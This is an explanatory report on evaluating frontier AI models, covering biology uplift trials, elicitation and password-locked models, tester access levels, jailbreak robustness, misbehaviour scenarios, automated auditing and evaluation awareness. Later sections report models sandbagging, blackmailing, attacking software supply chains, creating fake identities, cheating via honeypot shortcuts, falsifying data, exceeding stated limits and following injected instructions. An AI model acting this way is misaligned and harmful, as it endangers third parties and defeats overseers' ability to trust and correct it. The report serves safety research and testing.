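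Researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Two couriers who took no part in the analysis collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together before other staff tested them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

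Other results were somewhat better for people with models. Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of those without. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the customary 5% cut-off. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated typical improvement was about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had registered in advance.

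The trial was much less sensitive than planned. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of the control group and about 40% of the people with models would complete the core tasks, but fewer did. With so few successes, only the largest effects could be distinguished from chance. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

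The trial could still have detected a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to detect at least a fivefold uplift, and this trial's confidence interval excludes an effect that large on the core tasks. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

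The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project: obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one continuous process. It therefore understated the models' value if they are especially good at helping with these steps, and overstated how close a novice would get if these steps stop most people.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

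By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring most virologists on written troubleshooting questions. Yet a few months later, novices with access to o3 and competing models were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. A trial by Scale AI and SecureBio strengthens this contrast between written and laboratory work, because it used models of the same generation but included only written and computer-based tasks.

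Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. They described this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5. The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten of the trial's 57 participants answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without models.

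The written and laboratory trials both used models from mid-2025, so the models' age can't explain why the results differed. But the models' age does affect how far the laboratory result applies today.

One common explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from a chatbot's text. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If this explanation is right, models that score better on written tests will help novices little until something else, such as automated laboratory equipment, supplies the manual skill. But the trial also contains evidence against it. Experts had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells because it depends on technique, but more than half of the control group managed it.

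A reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. It examined a task that began with choosing the right materials from a list, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made it look as though the others lacked the hands-on skills.

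But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, some right and some wrong. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 12 of the full 56 (21%). The higher figure may overstate the group's laboratory skill, because people who plan correctly may also be better in the laboratory. Still, 27 of the 44 apparent failures of technique (61%) involved a mistake in the plan.

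Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. Mistaken advice is the most worrying explanation in terms of risk, because the next release can correct it but would not correct a lack of manual skill. No one has published a repeat of the full trial with 2026 models, so it is still unknown whether better advice would have produced many more successes.

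Novices may also use models poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with models scored 25.3% on a test of molecular biology, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Many tried to check the models' answers, which is usually sensible but can backfire when the user knows less than the model. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. If poor use is part of the explanation, uplift could rise as people gain practice or the products become easier to use, even if the models don't improve.

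Low statistical power adds to the uncertainty without favouring any of these explanations. The laboratory trial's results are compatible with no effect, a modest benefit or even a doubling of the success rate on the core tasks. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about current models.

Neither trial addresses what models do for people who already have laboratory training. Such people need less help to reach a dangerous level of skill and are better at spotting bad advice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that researchers should start piloting trials of expert uplift now, because these will be substantially harder to design and run. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.)

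### Comparing one model with another

Control groups without AI are becoming harder to maintain, as METR found while studying software developers. Its first trial, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that its data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it struggled to measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working at once.

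One way around the problem is to give everyone a model but vary which one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned researchers to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of their own active working time for the same task, making a model-training program run faster. Researchers with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

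Using a fixed task avoids a weakness of METR's earlier studies, in which developers worked on different tasks and could withhold those they didn't want to do without AI. However, the pilot covers only one task, which has an unusually clear measure of success. It also measures only the gain from switching models, not the uplift over working without AI.

A speed-up of 1.8 on one kind of work would speed up research as a whole by less if the other work took as long as before. If such tasks took up half of a researcher's time, the total time would fall to 0.5 + 0.5/1.8 ≈ 0.78 of what it was, an overall speed-up of about 1.3.

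The newest biology trial, from November 2026, used the same design. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 people wrote laboratory protocols, ten using a model called Beam and ten using the Chinese model Kimi K3. False names hid which model was which. An expert graded each protocol on 14 weighted points. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi scored zero, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

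Beam's developers concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift in biology, which is firmer than their evidence supports. The trial had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift over ordinary resources. The many zeros suggest that most novices would fail at this task with either model. But three of the 20 participants scored above zero, and a sample this small is compatible with a true share of such novices anywhere from about 3% to 38%. A developer worried about rare successes among thousands of users would want a narrower range.

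### Delay, cost and predicting uplift

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and the organisers added both. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, less than half the length of the laboratory work alone in Active Site's trial. GovAI concludes that long, rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules and proposes running them separately from releases, ideally every six months, to check whether benchmarks can be trusted. It sees a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, as a bigger obstacle than money.

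Trials can be much cheaper for tasks on a computer. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that testing each new model on 50 coding tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times that for experts in fields such as cybersecurity. This is cheaper partly because there is no control group. Testers would estimate how long each task takes without AI instead of measuring it, so any error in those estimates would carry over into the uplift result.

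Vaccaro and colleagues propose a different saving, which is to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would run trials on several models and fit an equation of the form

*U* ≈ β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ,

where *U* is the uplift ratio, each *B* is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that shows how much uplift changes with that score. When a new version came out, its developer would put the scores into the equation and run a full trial only if the predicted uplift crossed a threshold set in advance.

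The method would be fast and would reuse old trials, but it assumes that the link between scores and uplift stays the same from one model to the next. The mid-2025 results show how this assumption could fail. An equation fitted to written tasks would have predicted a large uplift in the laboratory, where the trial found little. An equation fitted to that laboratory trial could predict too little uplift for newer models if they have stopped giving the advice that held people back. Saturated benchmarks are a further problem, because their scores can no longer rise when uplift does.

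There is also very little data to fit. Vaccaro and colleagues list trials that yield nine uplift ratios, spread over four kinds of task and several grading methods. Three of the ratios are for reconstructing a virus: 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. An equation with three benchmarks could match three ratios exactly even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with biology, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the equation could predict a fourth.

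## Experiments on whether testing finds what a model can do

Predicting uplift from benchmark scores assumes that the scores reflect what a model can do. But weak elicitation can hide an ability, so a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, unless something such as memorised answers or lucky guesses has inflated it. Someone else, including someone who wants to misuse the model, may later elicit abilities that the testers missed.

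Researchers have studied how large this gap can be by measuring how much scores rise when testers try harder. They have also built models with a known hidden ability and checked which methods recover it.

### Ways to get more from a model

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main elicitation methods. A tester can word the prompt so that the model plans ahead or splits up the task, or give it tools such as a command line. The tester can also generate several answers and pick the best, have copies of the model criticise each other, or build a *scaffold*, software that organises the model's work over many steps. AISI warns that these methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a setup that suits one model may not suit its successor.

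Testers can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. In guidelines for developers, METR (2024) treated basic fine-tuning, suitable tools and the best available scaffold as the minimum, though it described its recommendations as reasoned guesses. The Frontier Model Forum says testers may learn little from a benchmark about an early-stage model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

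*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such improvements. Because different methods help on different benchmarks, the paper converts each gain into computing power. If a model trained with computing power *C* does as well with an improvement as a model trained with *C′* does without it, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

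Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the fine-tuning helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. It cost about 0.1% as much as the original training. By the same measure, having a model reason step by step was worth more than a 9-fold increase in training compute on many benchmarks. Picking the best of 100 candidate solutions was worth more than a 26-fold increase on a maths benchmark, but made the model 200 times as expensive to run.

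Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. They worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models, so the 2023 figures don't show how much improvement is still possible. The survey's practical advice is less dated. Because outsiders can improve a released model cheaply, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, meaning that protections should start at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous.

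### Larger computing budgets

More recent experiments have looked at how much computing a model may use during a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five public benchmarks with far more tokens than testers usually allow. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, software replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could also submit up to 999 answers.

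| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
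| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small largely because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a rise of about 25% on those benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

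The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The scoring was also lenient, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate new models more than old ones, and make progress look slower than it is.

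Token budget has a large effect on hacking results. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best recent models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI used the 2.5 million limit when it compared open-weight and closed models on short tasks. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

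In its hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. In symbols,

*S* ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *T*,

where *S* is the success rate, *T* is the number of tokens, *a* is a constant and *b* is the gain per doubling. Suppose that *b* is 3 points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.3 doublings and adds 13 points. Another 13 points would take a billion tokens. Testers therefore run out of money while the curve is still rising, and what they publish is a lower bound. Even a flat curve shows only that more of the same kind of effort has stopped helping.

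### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows how much of an ordinary model's ability testers have failed to find. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by making models whose full ability they knew, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model does a task well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. The researchers measured each model's ability with the password and then tried to recover that ability without the password.

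One way to express the result is as the share of the gap that a method closes:

recovery rate = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, the recovery rate is 40/50 = 80%.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a worked solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked performance on others, even when each had its own password.

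When Greenblatt and colleagues instead trained the locked model on a weaker model's answers, it outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own full ability, and more examples didn't close the gap. They pointed out that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude before testing its weapons and hacking skills, so those tests may have missed some of its ability. The problem gets worse as models become more capable than the people who would write the demonstrations.

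Testers who can recognise good answers but can't produce them can use reinforcement learning instead. It recovered most of the hidden coding performance, but did much worse on mathematics when the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution, because there was then almost nothing to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden ability, but *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. Only fine-tuning worked on the hardest case, writing code, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended that method.

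How well steering works depends on the method. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set the internal signal to its value when the model performs at its best, instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in eleven locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. (A rate above 100% means the edited model slightly outscored the one with the password.) On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the rates were 99%, 94% and 44%. The edits did not restore coherent answers in models with a sturdier kind of lock.

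This method is harder to use in practical testing because it needs a few examples of the model's best performance. The researchers could get these from the password-locked models by supplying the password. A tester who doesn't know whether a model is performing below its ability would have to find such examples some other way.

### Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, the model may already have had the ability, or the training may have supplied it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study of deliberate underperformance on tests (*sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify which ones did.

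Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task brought both underperforming models up to at least their full known ability. Training on a different task failed for the model that underperformed on only one test. The underperforming models were also hard to tell from the honest ones, because some honest models improved by 10 points or more after the same treatment. The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly before they could use training, and two afterwards.

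Training on a single demonstration raised an underperforming model's score on a set of hacking tasks by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. This suggests that the training did more than remove the password lock. The model may have learned something new from the demonstration, or the training may have brought out an ability that the password had not.

Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one matters for deciding who could misuse the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so an ability that appears after a little training is part of the risk in both cases. If a model is available only through a website that doesn't allow fine-tuning, its users can't get an ability that has to be taught.

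The amount of training needed to produce a behaviour may help show whether the model already had it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), adjusting 5% of the trainable values was enough to make Google's Gemma 3 express distress, a tendency the researchers already knew it had. Teaching it to answer in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence took at least 25%. Dangerous skills might not follow the same pattern as these quirks of behaviour.

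### Why natural cases may differ

Greenblatt and colleagues doubted that a password is a good stand-in for whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model, because a locked model can follow one simple rule, while real obstacles may depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained the model to do the task well before locking it, which probably left the skill easy to recover. An ability that a model learned incidentally during its original training might be harder to find.

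Their own results give slight evidence of this. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. They all eventually unlocked, with fairly few examples.

Reinforcement learning may also have had an unusually easy job, because the locked models had learned to imitate a weak but genuine attempt at each task and so sometimes succeeded by chance. A model without that training might never find the right approach. Taylor and colleagues add that if a model underperforms in pursuit of its own goals, its abilities may be harder to elicit than those of a model locked with a password. Both of the underperforming models in their main contest came from the same 70-billion-parameter model, and Le's largest had 32 billion parameters, so none of this work directly tests frontier models.

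These experiments also test only whether training can recover something that the right prompt would have revealed. They don't measure what a model could do with better tools, a better scaffold or twenty times the tokens, and the lack of these is a common reason for a low score. A high recovery rate on locked models is good evidence that fine-tuning is worth doing, but it doesn't estimate the share of a natural model's ability that testers will find.

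### What outside testers are allowed to do

Testers can fine-tune a model or edit its internal signals only if the developer permits it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With *black-box* access, testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. They may get a version without refusals or filters. *Grey-box* access adds fine-tuning on the testers' own data and a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access lets testers inspect and change the internal signals and choose how training adjusts the model.

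A tester who knows what was in the training data can guess which skills to look for. The developer's own test results and details of its prompts and tools help the tester tell whether a model failed because it lacks an ability or because the test was set up badly.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time before release | Might suit |
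|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the results |

The 20 days are business days and come from the European Union's code of practice, which considers that long enough for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though elsewhere in the paper they say one week. By time alone, that was below even AL1. SecureBio's three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the 20 days.

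With one to three weeks, testers can run existing benchmarks and try basic prompts. They seldom have time to build a scaffold for the new model or repeat a test that went wrong. The investigators in Taylor's contest also ran out of time to set up training on the hacking tasks, so they missed the second underperforming model, which a single demonstration would probably have exposed. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version tested may end up quite different from the one it releases.

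The main objection to deeper access is security. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge would be valuable to an attacker if it leaked. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry trade secrets between them, and a malicious evaluator could use an unfiltered model to plan an attack. Supervising this access also takes up the developer's staff time.

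Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised visits. Developers can offer many grey-box and white-box tools through an interface that keeps the model on their own servers. This is a strong answer to the fear that someone will copy the model. It protects less against misuse of what evaluators learn, because someone who finds a way past a filter will still know it after the test ends. For that risk, developers have to rely on contracts and careful vetting.

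Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today. They describe AL3 as experimental, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence that such methods uncover hidden abilities comes from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can examine without the developer's permission.

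## Adversarial tests of safeguards and behaviour

A model's hidden abilities are less dangerous if outsiders can't access them and the model doesn't use them harmfully on its own. People or programs test safeguards by attacking them and recording how much effort it takes to obtain prohibited help. Testers study behaviour by putting a model in a situation where its task conflicts with its instructions or someone's interests, and recording what it does.

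### How long safeguards hold

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give prohibited help. A universal jailbreak works for many different requests, so an attacker who has one can reuse it for each step of a plan. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

Since every system fails eventually, AISI reports how long its experts need to break each one. They aim for a universal jailbreak that elicits prohibited information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. In one comparison, they used requests about biological misuse to attack two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as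 long.

That comparison involves only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team said that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Basic attacks that anyone could find still worked on some companies' recent systems. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair copies that other people are running.

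The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a newer figure from May: AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's latest chatbot. The increase from the earlier ten minutes for non-biological requests suggests that strong protection has begun to spread beyond biology. But the two tests used different models and perhaps different standards of success, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

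A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find would take a novice far longer, as AISI points out, and a real attacker also risks the company noticing and closing the account. But those hours measure only the first discovery, and anyone who then obtains the jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. In February 2026 AISI introduced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours no longer measure all the effort an attack takes. A successful jailbreak does not prove that the model's information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

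Automated attacks can also be used to measure the chance that a model withstands a given number of attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Even a small failure rate matters when an attacker can try many times. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts by OpenAI's attacking program to hijack an agent through the material it reads, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would still succeed at least once about 19% of the time (1 − 0.9979^100 ≈ 0.19), down from 98%. After trying 1,810 selected attacks of this type, the security company Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

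A model may also have learned to resist only the attacks used in its training. OpenAI checked for this by taking half of its fixed attack prompts from a program it had not used to produce training data. Astra refused at high rates on this mixed set, which is some evidence that its resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks.

More capable models are not automatically harder to attack. UK AISI found, in data from a public attack competition, that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences. Protection can also get worse from one version to the next. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks fall in the GPT-6.2 models and adjusted what they refuse. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2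 Astra rarely refused once its filters were off, which is another reason to test each version and each layer of protection separately.

### Scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave

In *Agentic Misalignment* (partly reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026), a prominent 2025 study of this type, Anthropic gave models considerable autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals. In one scenario, a model could try to prevent an impending event by blackmailing someone. Other scenarios offered opportunities for corporate espionage, and the most extreme allowed actions that could lead to someone's death. Models from every major provider tested were willing to do at least some of these things. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. It knew of no such case in real use.

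How often a model misbehaves can depend strongly on what its rules say. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, against simulated outside projects. It also created fake identities to deceive the projects' developers. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they excluded it more explicitly.

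The clearer rule evidently prevented most of the violations. That is encouraging for developers who can write good instructions, but users often don't state a task's limits. AISI examined a subset of runs and found that Astra had considered those limits in all of them, but often exceeded them anyway.

AISI found that Astra acted out of bounds more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found the opposite in a *honeypot* test, which tempts a model with a forbidden shortcut. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

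OpenAI had not built training exercises around such honeypots, but its training did penalise cheating in other settings, so the result is some evidence that Astra generalised from that training. However, Astra looks better than Sol in one scenario and worse in another, so neither test alone is enough to rank their general behaviour.

Apollo Research tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra entered false labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra entered no false labels in 20,000 runs. A test with 100 runs would probably have missed Astra's falsifications.

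### Using one model to audit another

Writing a convincing scenario by hand takes time, and testers may overlook situations in which a model would misbehave. In *automated auditing*, testers describe a behaviour that concerns them, and an auditor model writes and runs scenarios to look for it. Anthropic's Petri is a widely used tool for this. Its auditor plays the user and can invent the results of the tested model's commands. Another model then reads the transcript and scores the behaviour. AISI used Petri for its supply-chain tests, so Astra's attacks reached no real network.

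AISI also used the tool in a study published in November 2025, which it says covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. The auditor simulated an AI company where the tested model worked as a research assistant. Each scenario combined four factors: the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the model faced replacement, and how much autonomy it had. Varying one factor at a time can show which ones change the model's behaviour.

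An auditor can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try different continuations, creating several branches. If the model misbehaves in one branch out of ten, testers can report that it misbehaved at least once or that it misbehaved 10% of the time. Reporting whether it misbehaved at least once suits a search for possible failures, while the rate is closer to the model's usual behaviour in that scenario. As with repeated attempts at a hacking task, trying more branches raises the chance of seeing at least one failure.

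AISI later tested Astra in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage of safety research and very few refusals to help with it. Developers now publish the results of automated audits when they release a model. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

Automation introduces its own errors. The auditor may generate an implausible reply, and the scoring model may misinterpret what happened. In AISI's supply-chain tests, Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation.

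### Do contrived scenarios exaggerate the danger?

Critics object that a scenario may leave a model few acceptable ways to succeed, and that testers can keep revising the scenario until the model misbehaves. OpenAI repeatedly revised one test to provoke unwanted communication between agents. In it, an agent with a browsing task found a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information and do other improper things. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Because OpenAI had refined the test to provoke this behaviour, Sol's rate is not an estimate of how often it would behave this way in real browsing tasks.

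Defenders of these tests reply that they are looking for possible failures, not estimating how often they occur. One case of blackmail shows that a model's training hasn't ruled it out, and gives the developer something to investigate. This is a good answer as long as nobody treats the published percentage as a forecast. Estimating how often rare behaviour occurs requires different methods and a sample that resembles real use.

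A stronger objection is that a model may misbehave because it has correctly concluded that nobody will get hurt. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated. AISI's contribution to OpenAI's system card acknowledges that if Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the results are notably weaker evidence about real situations. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their permitted limits, so a model's belief that it is in a test does not guarantee that its actions are harmless.

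Contrived scenarios can also make a model look safer than it is. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI's results are consistent with a "whack-a-mole" approach to safety training, which would leave the underlying misalignment unresolved. If so, Astra's perfect record on the honeypot might not carry over to other temptations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI found cheating in all five models it had tested.

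### Measuring evaluation awareness

A test may make a model look too dangerous or too safe, depending on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness in three main ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

The most direct method is to show a model transcripts and ask whether each comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues developed this approach in 2025, using separate groups of ordinary chats and agentic coding sessions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) keeps that division and updates the material, with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real deployment. It generates the evaluation transcripts afresh with each model, so they reflect that model's behaviour rather than another model's.

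The mix of transcripts affects how to read the scores. A model that always answered "test" would be right 55% of the time (413 of 746). The tests also include more chats, and the real transcripts include relatively more coding sessions, so a model that labelled every chat a test and every agentic session real would be right 62% of the time (460 of 746). It therefore helps to look at the results for chats and agentic sessions separately.

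Even an excellent score shows only that a model can spot tests when asked. To find out whether it does so unprompted, researchers search its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, for mentions of being tested. Usually another model reads this reasoning and picks out quotations that people can check. This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Transformer argues that Astra may suspect tests more often than its written reasoning shows, because it puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did.

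Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signals associated with the idea of being tested. These signals can reveal awareness that does not appear in the model's written reasoning. However, a signal may show that the model considered the possibility of a test without showing that this changed what it did.

The figures below come from three documents. OpenAI's system card reports Apollo's tests and OpenAI's own simulations. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 card.

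| Model | What the testers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Mentions in Apollo's tests, very high effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions in Apollo's tests, very high effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions in Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mentions in simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions in simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of suspecting a test | about 29% |
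| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 43% |

A model's rate of evaluation awareness depends on the tests and on how much reasoning the model does. Astra's figures range from 9.6% to 50.6%. The figures for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2 aren't comparable, because the newer measure counts only cases in which awareness appeared to shape a decision.

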